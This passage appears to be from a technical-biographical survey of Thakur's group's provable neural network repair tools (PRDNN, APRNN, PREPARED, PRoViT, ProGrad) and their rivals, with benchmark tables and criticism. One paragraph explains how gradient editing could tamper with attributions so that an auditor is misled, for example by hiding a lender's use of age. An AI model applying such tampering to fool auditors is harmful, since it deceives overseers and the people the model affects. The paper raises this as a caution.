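The tool, PRDNN, first repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. Sotoudeh and Thakur kept nine of its classes, on which it was 93.6% accurate, and took 752 photographs from a collection that image classifiers commonly get wrong. SqueezeNet classified about 18% of them correctly. Both PRDNN and fine-tuning corrected all 752. Repairing the best layer with PRDNN took about eight and a half minutes and caused a drawdown, or loss of accuracy on other images, of 5.3%. Fine-tuning took 82 minutes with a drawdown of 15.4% in one setting, and 153 minutes with a drawdown of 13.4% in another.

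The time comparison understates the time PRDNN needs, because nobody knew in advance which layer would be best to repair. Trying all ten layers took over four hours in sequence, or 86 minutes in parallel. The best layer was also chosen by its drawdown on the same validation images used for the reported figure. PRDNN found a repair for seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed for two, and timed out on one.

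The second test used a classifier of handwritten digits that was 96.5% accurate on clean images but about 20% accurate on images with artificial fog. Each line in the specification ran from a clean image to its foggy version, and every image along it had to keep the correct label. Fine-tuning used as many points sampled from the lines as PRDNN had key points (16,024 for 100 lines). Each cell gives drawdown, then generalization to other foggy images, in percentage points.

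| Lines | PRDNN, layer 2 | PRDNN, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, larger steps | Fine-tuning, smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 (timed out) | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

With 25 or more lines and smaller steps, fine-tuning gained 11 to 18 points more than PRDNN, and its drawdown was lower than that of the layer 3 repair. It also took less than two seconds, while the layer 2 repair took 11 minutes with 100 lines. These results are more favorable to fine-tuning than Sotoudeh and Thakur's description, which says that it sometimes generalizes slightly better but has higher drawdown. PRDNN's advantages on this task are that it guarantees the repair for every point on the lines and has no step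 size that could be set badly.

For the third test, they repaired an ACAS Xu network that violated a safety property, which allows either of two advisories in certain situations. A linear program cannot express "either", so at each key point they required whichever of the two advisories the network already ranked higher. They used ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space, which gave over 150,000 key points. The repair succeeded only in the last layer and took 21.2 seconds.

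The repaired network corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations outside the repair set, a generalization of 94.69%. It also kept all 5,466 correct answers in a matching set, so the drawdown was zero. Fine-tuning fixed slightly more violations but made 650 correct answers wrong. A version of fine-tuning that changed one layer and stopped early fixed all the known violations when applied to either of the last two layers, with a drawdown below 1%. However, it left at least ten of the sampled repair points wrong, compared with three for the original network.

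The guarantee covers little of the input space, as the 290 remaining violations show. It applies to ten two-dimensional slices, because computing linear regions in more dimensions was not practical on a network of this size. PRDNN also repairs only one layer at a time, and the repaired network is no longer a standard one.

### A rival method

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, also objected that a decoupled network can be discontinuous and that changing its weights can alter outputs far from the fault. In the small example above, the point-repaired network jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, where the original network is continuous.

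Their tool, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network to it. On the faulty linear region, the patch adds a linear correction, chosen to minimize its largest value. Outside the region, the correction falls steeply but continuously to zero.

Fu and Li used each tool to correct a network's output on 100 misclassified test images of digits. Test accuracy started at 98.0%, rose to 99.0% with REASSURE and fell to 96.1% with PRDNN. On a simplified collision-avoidance network with 87 faulty regions, REASSURE lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, and PRDNN lowered it to 85.6%. These results support the objection about distant side effects. The 100 corrected digits make up 1% of the 10,000 test images and so account for REASSURE's whole gain, which means the results don't show that its repairs help with other inputs.

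### Keeping the architecture

In 2021 Thakur won two awards for early-career researchers, each with a grant running to 2026. The National Science Foundation's CAREER award funds "Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks". The Department of Energy's Early Career award funds "AutoNeurify", a project on building machine learning into high-performance computing applications. UC Davis promoted him to associate professor in 2022.

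Both grants supported the next method, which Thakur developed with his doctoral students Zhe Tao and Stephanie Nawas and the undergraduate Jacqueline Mitchell. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) returns to a single copy of the weights. Its tool, APRNN, stops neurons from switching by adding constraints to the linear program. If a neuron is active for a listed input, its sum must stay at or above zero after the repair, and if it is inactive, below zero.

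Under these constraints, the output is linear in one layer's weights together with the biases (the constants added to each sum) of that layer and all later ones. Changing weights in two layers at once would break this linearity by multiplying unknowns together, but biases are only added. Tao and colleagues found that letting the later biases change improved the repairs in practice.

Their example is the network

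N(x) = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5

At inputs −1.5 and −0.5, the network outputs 0.25 and −0.25, but both outputs must lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. Only the first neuron is active at these inputs. The solver keeps it active and the others inactive while changing its weight from −1 to −0.4 and the final bias from −0.5 to −0.2, which makes the outputs 0.1 and −0.1. Because the network is linear between these two inputs, the outputs for all inputs between them also lie in the required range.

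Suppose the output must also lie in [0, 0.4] for every x in a second interval, from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two ends gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at x = 2 is 0.53 because the second neuron switches there. PRDNN would add x = 2 as a key point. APRNN instead requires the second neuron to be inactive at both ends. The solver changes ReLU(x − 2) to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which switches at x = 3. The network is now linear on the whole interval, so a second linear program has to correct only the two ends.

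In a deep network, APRNN can repeat the first step for successive groups of layers, so the final repair may change weights in many layers. It needs only the corners of the original polytope and never lists linear regions, so it is not restricted to two dimensions as PRDNN is.

### APRNN against the other tools

Tao and colleagues gave each tool the first 100 foggy digits and measured generalization on 9,000 others. Each table cell lists drawdown, generalization and repair time.

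| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 100 | 1.28% / 31.53% / 5 s | 2.13% / 23.34% / 187 s | 0% / 0% / 490 s |
| 9 layers, width 100 | 2.72% / 19.13% / 92 s | 9.55% / 9.18% / 11 s | 0% / 0% / 1,503 s |
| 9 layers, width 200 | 1.38% / 24.69% / 372 s | 3.92% / 6.55% / 15 s | 0% / 0% / 15,356 s |

APRNN had the highest generalization on all three networks, although PRDNN was faster on two. A simple lookup table matched REASSURE's drawdown and generalization in under a second. This agrees with Fu and Li's results, since a patch that changes almost nothing outside the faulty regions is unlikely to help elsewhere.

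PRDNN ran out of memory on two much larger image classifiers, ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million). APRNN repaired both to classify 50 foggy photographs correctly, taking 44 minutes for ResNet152 and 32 for VGG19, with drawdowns of 1.32% and 0.02%. Their accuracy on the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog rose by 19 and 23 percentage points, though this was an easier test than new photographs would have been.

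Another specification used five foggy images of the digit 8, each rotated to seven angles. The seven versions of each image were the corners of a polytope in the 784-dimensional space of images, and the network had to classify every point inside as an 8. APRNN repaired all five polytopes in 59 seconds. PRDNN took 3,834 seconds to repair an approximation made of two-dimensional pieces, and the repaired network still violated the full specification. REASSURE did not finish in a day. It finished when given only 500 sample points, but the resulting network had 2,117 times as many parameters and took a minute to classify one image.

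This guarantee covers blends of the seven images, but a blend of two rotated 8s is not an 8 rotated to the angle halfway between them. Tao and colleagues therefore also tested the five digits at every whole degree from −30 to 30. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 99.3%, though unlike the result for blends, this one is not proved.

APRNN's strongest result is on the ACAS Xu network. Tao and colleagues first repaired the network on 24 five-dimensional boxes containing violations, which took 56 seconds. The repair also removed all the known violations outside the boxes, with a drawdown of 0.60%. PRDNN, which could work only on sample points from the boxes, took 848 seconds and fixed 92.58% of the outside violations, with a slightly lower drawdown of 0.45%. Tao and colleagues then divided the whole input region of the network's five safety properties into 27,600 polytopes and repaired the network on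 all of them in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably satisfies the five properties for every valid input, whereas PRDNN's guarantee had covered ten slices and one property. Tao and colleagues give no drawdown for this global repair, so its effect on the rest of the network's advice is unknown.

### The price of a stricter problem

APRNN's constraints are sufficient but not necessary for meeting the specification. A network can satisfy a specification while its neurons switch inside the polytope, and APRNN excludes such repairs. It can therefore miss a repair that exists, and the one it finds is the smallest only among those that meet its constraints.

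In the example network, the output is 0.5 for every input from 2 upwards. Suppose it must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. No straight line meets all three constraints, because its value at x = 3 would be the average of the other two, which is at most 0.45. PRDNN fails because it keeps all three points in one linear region. APRNN also fails if its constraints keep them together, but it finds a repair if the user tells it to treat the first point as if it were at x = 1.5, where the second neuron is inactive. APRNN does not determine which such choice will work.

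According to Tao and colleagues, REASSURE also fails on this case, returning an incorrect network without detecting the conflict. Fu and Li, however, claim that REASSURE, their method, always finds a correct repair. The counterexample has three repair points in one linear region, so it does not affect REASSURE's guarantee for a single point.

APRNN can handle some activation functions that are not piecewise linear by pushing every neuron onto a straight part of its curve, but this can change the network a lot. In a network using GELU, the activation function used in most language models, repairing 100 foggy digits raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 13.8 points but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 42.2 points.

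The number of corners is the other obstacle. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so allowing every pixel of a 784-pixel digit to vary slightly gives a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, far too many to list. APRNN took about three hours and 40 minutes to handle a box in which 16 pixels varied, which has 65,536 corners. The full box has only 1,568 faces, two for each pixel, and Tao and colleagues proposed developing a method that works from the faces as the next challenge.

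## Editing larger models and his stated aims, 2024–2026

The following year, Tao and Thakur removed the need to list corners. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) describes PREPARED, a tool that guarantees a network's outputs for a whole box of inputs by working from the range of each input. "Provable editing" is their newer name for provable repair.

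### Bounds that depend on the new weights

PREPARED is a form of interval analysis in which the weights are unknowns. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(w·x), where w is currently 1 and x can be anything in [1,3]. Its output must be at most 2.4. The largest value of w·x is 3w if w is positive and w if it is negative, but the sign of the new w isn't known in advance. PREPARED therefore introduces a variable v and requires both v ≥ w and v ≥ 3w, so that v is an upper bound on w·x in either case. The bound y on the ReLU's output must satisfy y ≥ v and y ≥ 0. Adding y ≤ 2.4 completes a linear program, and the smallest change to w that satisfies it lowers w from 1 to 0.8.

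The upper bound for a neuron that takes all 784 pixels of a digit as input needs only two such inequalities per pixel, whereas APRNN would have to list every corner of the box.

PREPARED can change weights in only one layer at a time. The inputs to later layers are unknown bounds, and their product with unknown weights would be nonlinear, so PREPARED can change only the biases there. Bounding each neuron separately also loses information. If two neurons both output x and the network subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0, but with x in [1,3] the bounds allow anything from −2 to 2. PREPARED may therefore change a network more than necessary or fail to find an edit that exists.

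Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on benchmarks from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. For comparison, they alternated existing editing methods with a verifier until the verifier confirmed the result. PREPARED solved all 423 problems that involved one violated property, taking at most 45 seconds. The method based on DL2, which trains with a penalty for violations, solved 185 in ten minutes each, and the one based on APRNN solved 117. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED solved 62 of 66 problems, compared with 45 for the DL2 method and 48 for the APRNN method. The benchmarks include no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't show how useful the edited networks still were.

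The tests on image classifiers do measure accuracy. A classifier is locally robust at an image if it labels the image correctly whenever each pixel value changes by no more than a small amount. For each of two networks, Tao and Thakur took 50 foggy images that the network misclassified and required local robustness at all of them. In the table, SABR and STAPS are training methods designed for robustness. Each cell gives the number of images with proven robustness, the accuracy on the ordinary test set, how many of 200 similar images were classified correctly, and the time.

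| Method | CIFAR-10 (79.24% accurate before) | TinyImageNet (28.85% accurate before) |
|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 / 75.25% / 189 / 88 s | 50 / 28.16% / 149 / 663 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 / 73.59% / 197 / 4,780 s | 47 / 22.83% / 190 / timed out at 4 hours |
| SABR with verifier | 50 / 57.10% / 200 / 38 s | 50 / 20.24% / 192 / 230 s |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 / 57.38% / 197 / 15 s | 50 / 20.84% / 191 / 112 s |
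| APRNN | 5 / 78.96% / 113 / 20 s | 12 / 28.75% / 115 / 417 s |

PREPARED kept the most accuracy among the methods that met the whole specification, but its rivals did better on similar images, by a wide margin on TinyImageNet. It also made BERT, a language model used here to classify sentence sentiment, provably robust on all 66 sentences in one set and all 26 in another. Before the edits, the verifier had confirmed robustness on 60 and 24 of them. BERT's accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52% with the first set and 82.42% with the second.

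The last test used a network that predicts how a plume of hot rock rises through the Earth's mantle. Such a flow must conserve mass, and nothing may cross the edge of the simulated region. After ordinary training, the network had a prediction error of 0.26% but violated conservation of mass by about 10⁻⁵. Editing with PREPARED reduced that violation to about 10⁻¹², the same as in the simulation data, and reduced the violation at the boundary from 0.59 to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. It also raised the prediction error to 0.50%. The edit covered all blends of the training points, which matters because a simulation can pass through states that nobody sampled.

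### Repairing vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another through many layers. APRNN cannot edit most of these layers, but the last one is a weighted sum that gives each label a score. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PRoViT, a tool that edits only this last layer.

A last layer could already be repaired with a linear program, but the program is large when there are 1,000 labels. PRoViT changes only the weights for labels that appear in the repair set. If the set contains only traffic lights and street signs, the other 998 scores do not change. For each image, the program requires the correct score to exceed both the other edited score and the highest score the original network gave to any label. The second condition puts the correct score above all 998 unchanged scores, so they need no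 separate constraints. For 700 images, this reduced the repair time from 28,115 seconds to 261. The standard program ran out of memory on larger sets, while PRoViT repaired 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds with a drawdown of 0.12%.

PRoViT can also fine-tune the last layer until every listed image is correct, or run one round of fine-tuning and then use the linear program to complete the repair. Nawas and colleagues tested all three variants on 2,000 weather-damaged images from four classes. They measured generalization on other photographs from the same classes. Each cell gives drawdown, then generalization.

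| Network | Linear program | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 0.01% / 43.82% | 0.22% / 53.40% | 0.08% / 49.07% |
| DeiT (transformer) | −0.01% / 44.76% | 0.28% / 54.33% | −0.01% / 50.01% |
| ResNet152 | 11.28% / 52.90% | 77.92% / 56.58% | 77.87% / 55.94% |
| VGG19 | 1.03% / 50.14% | 56.01% / 52.92% | 45.97% / 52.68% |

ResNet152 has the highest generalization in the table, but fine-tuning left it with an overall accuracy of about 0.4%, which is what a network would score if it recognised only the four repaired classes. The generalization test contains only those classes, so it doesn't measure accuracy on the others, and its results mean little unless drawdown is also low.

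On the transformers, the combined method kept drawdown below 1% even with 10,000 images from 20 classes. Nawas and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why last-layer repair works so much better on transformers than on the older designs.

### Constraining gradients instead of outputs

Some requirements concern a network's gradients, which measure how fast its output changes with each input. For example, a controller may be required not to react too sharply to a sensor. Gradients are also used to attribute a network's output to individual pixels or words. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), a spotlight paper at NeurIPS, introduces ProGrad, which changes a network's weights as little as possible so that its gradients at specified inputs satisfy given linear inequalities.

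For a network with three layers of weights W₁, W₂ and W₃, the gradient at an input is

W₃ · D₂ · W₂ · D₁ · W₁

Here D₁ and D₂ have a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. If all the weights are unknown, the expression multiplies unknowns together. The entries of D₁ and D₂ can also jump between 0 and 1 as the weights change. The problem is NP-hard in general.

ProGrad avoids both difficulties by changing the weights of only one layer, along with the biases, and by requiring every neuron to stay active or inactive as before. The second requirement is a set of linear inequalities, as in APRNN. D₁ and D₂ are then constants, and the gradient is a product of known matrices and one unknown matrix, so it is linear in the unknown weights. Tao and Thakur call this expression the conditional variable gradient because it equals the network's real gradient if no neuron switches. The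 inequalities that constrain the gradient and those that stop neurons from switching, together with the size of the change, form a linear program.

The small network w₂·ReLU(w₁·x) shows why one layer must stay fixed. At an input where the neuron is active, the gradient is w₁·w₂, which is 0.6 when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.3. If the gradient must be at least 1, the constraint w₁·w₂ ≥ 1 is not linear when both weights can change. Fixing w₁ at 2 gives the linear constraint 2w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest edit that satisfies it raises w₂ by 0.2, to 0.5. Raising both weights by about 0.163 would also work and would change each weight by less than 0.2, but ProGrad does not search for such edits.

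The edit also changes the output, raising it from 0.6 to 1 at x = 1. If the output matters too, the user can add constraints on it to the same linear program.

### Experiments with ProGrad

For image classifiers, Tao and Thakur constrained the heat maps produced by Grad-CAM, which show the image regions that raise a class's score. They chose noisy photographs that two ResNet networks misclassified despite classifying the clean versions correctly. Each noisy photograph's heat map had to match that of its clean version at every point, to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 100 images, or 0.05 for 1,000.

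For language models, Tao and Thakur constrained Integrated Gradients, the attribution method that Sotoudeh and Thakur had studied in 2019. They edited Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (1.7 billion), which labeled sentences as positive or negative. For each model, they picked sentences that it mislabeled and a larger model from the same family labeled correctly. The edit had to bring the small model's attributions for the correct label within 0.05 of the larger model's for 100 sentences, or within 0.1 for 200. The table gives the share of heat-map points or word attributions within the tolerance, and accuracy on a separate set of ordinary examples.

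| Model and edit set | Within tolerance, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, 100 images | 7.06% → 100% | 78.31% → 78.08% | 22 min |
| ResNet152, 1,000 images | 30.85% → 100% | 78.31% → 77.43% | 3 h 51 min |
| ResNet50, 100 images | 7.35% → 100% | 76.13% → 75.38% | 25 min |
| ResNet50, 1,000 images | 31.21% → 100% | 76.13% → 74.33% | 3 h 37 min |
| Llama 3, 100 sentences | 25.45% → 100% | 60.55% → 60.67% | 9 min |
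| Llama 3, 200 sentences | 38.15% → 100% | 60.55% → 59.63% | 10 min |
| Qwen 3, 100 sentences | 26.55% → 100% | 85.89% → 88.19% | 28 min |
| Qwen 3, 200 sentences | 35.73% → 100% | 85.89% → 88.07% | 32 min |

Three fine-tuning methods designed to preserve Grad-CAM got at most 35% of the points within tolerance. On 4,000 images with other noise levels, ProGrad raised the share within a looser tolerance of 0.1 from 33% to 42% for ResNet152, so the effect only partly carries over to similar images.

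The comparison for the language models is weaker. It was with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, general training methods not designed to control attributions. In seven of the eight runs with these methods, final accuracy was between 49% and 51%, about the score from giving every sentence the same label. Tao and Thakur had selected the settings that satisfied the most attribution constraints, without regard to accuracy. In the eighth run, fine-tuning brought Qwen 3 to 89.22%, higher than ProGrad did.

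In a final experiment, a small network learned the function sin x − x cos x, whose gradient always lies between −x and x. After ordinary training, the network's gradient broke these limits at 4.30% of the points. ProGrad removed every violation in ten seconds and cut the output error about a hundredfold. The linear program also minimised that error, so the constraints alone don't explain the improvement. The guarantee covers only the 2,048 training points.

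ProGrad edited only the last layer in all of these experiments. No ReLU follows that layer, so the gradient is always linear in the layer's weights. The experiments therefore show that last-layer edits can control attributions in fairly large models, but they don't test the part of the method that keeps neurons from switching on or off.

### What a matching attribution establishes

For the listed sentences, ProGrad guarantees that each word's relative contribution to the score of the correct answer is close to what it is in the larger model. This guarantee applies only to an approximation of the integral that averages the gradient at 25 points.

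Editing a model's attributions does not guarantee that the model gives the correct answer. An attribution describes changes in a score, and the correct answer's score can depend on the right words and still be lower than the wrong answer's. Tao and Thakur show one sentence whose label the edit corrected, but they don't report how many of the 100 or 200 sentences it corrected. Llama 3 matched the larger model's attributions on every listed sentence, yet its accuracy on other sentences barely changed from 60.55%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

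All the layers before the last are unchanged, so the small model extracts the same information from a sentence as before and only combines it differently at the end. A match therefore doesn't mean that the small model now processes language as the larger one does.

Tao and Thakur acknowledge that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with a network's explanations. A lender, for example, could set the gradient with respect to age to zero for the applicants an auditor is likely to check, and leave the network sensitive to age for everyone else. An auditor can therefore rely on attributions as evidence about a model only if nobody has optimised the model to produce them.

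### Outside tests and criticism

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, criticise PRDNN and APRNN for keeping neurons from switching and for having to list too many cases. They also argue that both tools concentrate their changes in the last few layers, which damages the network's other decisions.

Their own tool, ProRepair, does not change the last layers. If the network classifies a stop sign as a yield sign, ProRepair looks for nearby internal values that the last layers would classify as "stop". Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers until the sign produces values close to these. To repair a region of inputs, ProRepair repairs the worst violation it can find, runs a verifier, splits any part that fails, and repeats. The guarantee comes from the verifier, so ProRepair can fail on regions that are too hard to verify.

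Ma and colleagues tested the tools on image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause a wrong answer. Each tool had to correct 50 images. In one test on traffic signs, accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 8.4% with PRDNN, to 5.4% with APRNN, and to 96.7% with ProRepair. But in one test on CIFAR-10, PRDNN and APRNN both kept accuracy above 92%, while ProRepair lowered it to 90.5%. ProRepair still corrected about 90% of other images with the trigger in that test, compared with 37% for PRDNN and 30% for APRNN.

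On ACAS Xu, ProRepair made all 36 faulty networks satisfy a safety property, while APRNN succeeded on eight. APRNN's result depends on how finely the user divides the input region beforehand. Ma and colleagues used just over 500 pieces, while Tao and colleagues had used 27,600 for five properties in 2023, so a finer division might have helped. A finer division would not remove APRNN's limit on dimensions, however. ProRepair succeeded on 49 of 50 tasks in which all 784 pixels of a digit image could vary slightly, which is far too many dimensions for APRNN.

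Ma and colleagues did not test PREPARED, although it had appeared a year earlier and neither lists corners nor stops neurons from switching. Their results therefore show that ProRepair improves on Thakur's 2021 and 2023 tools, but not that it improves on PREPARED. PRoViT did poorly on ResNet152, which supports Ma and colleagues' objection to editing the last layers, but its results on transformers show that the objection doesn't hold for every architecture.

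*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 methods under uniform conditions. It lists PRDNN and APRNN among 36 candidates but tests neither, so it does not directly evaluate Thakur's work. Of the provable tools discussed here, it tests only REASSURE. Methods that retrain the whole model fixed the most errors, and all the methods worked less well on larger models. No method achieved the best fixing results while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and the answers users already relied on. Damage to fairness, for example, would not show up in the drawdown figures from Thakur's group.

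### Other current work

Thakur still works on ordinary software. The Davis Automated Reasoning Group now infers how functions signal errors by alternating static analysis with prompts to a large language model. Thakur earlier approached this problem with learned embeddings. The group also worked with Microsoft Research to build a verified implementation of DICE, a standard for checking what software a device loads when it starts. Microsoft has deployed this implementation on its Azure cloud service.

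Another project checks software for density functional theory, a method for computing the electronic properties of matter. The theory depends on a quantity whose exact formula nobody knows, so researchers have developed hundreds of approximations. Physicists have proved that the exact formula must satisfy certain conditions, and the group uses formal methods to check whether the code for each approximation satisfies them. In July 2025 Thakur received a grant from a joint programme of the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy on the correctness of scientific computing.

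The University of California offers companies a patent-pending technology for provable editing, listed as *Technique for Safe and Trusted AI*, with Tao and Thakur as inventors. PRoViT's code is public, but Tao and Thakur have not released ProGrad's, citing intellectual property restrictions, which makes its results harder for others to check. Tao completed his doctorate in June 2026, and Thakur co-chaired the programme committee of the 2026 Static Analysis Symposium.

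### Stated aims

As of late 2026, Thakur is still an associate professor at Davis. He writes on his homepage that AI now makes decisions in safety-critical systems and produces a growing share of deployed code, and he describes the correctness of AI and of the code it generates as central to his research. On its own page, his group calls this work increasingly urgent and says it tries to move its tools into industry. Neither page covers AI regulation or catastrophic risks from AI.

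Thakur comes closest to the wider debate on AI safety in the PREPARED paper, where he and Tao write that provable editing needs a formal statement of what the network must do. For some goals, such as the safety of a chatbot, they say that such a statement may be difficult or impossible to write. They cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, as evidence of progress. Possible approaches include simpler specifications that stand in for complex goals, and specifications learned from data. With either approach, a proof would show that the network meets the substitute specification, but someone would still have to judge how well that specification captures safety.
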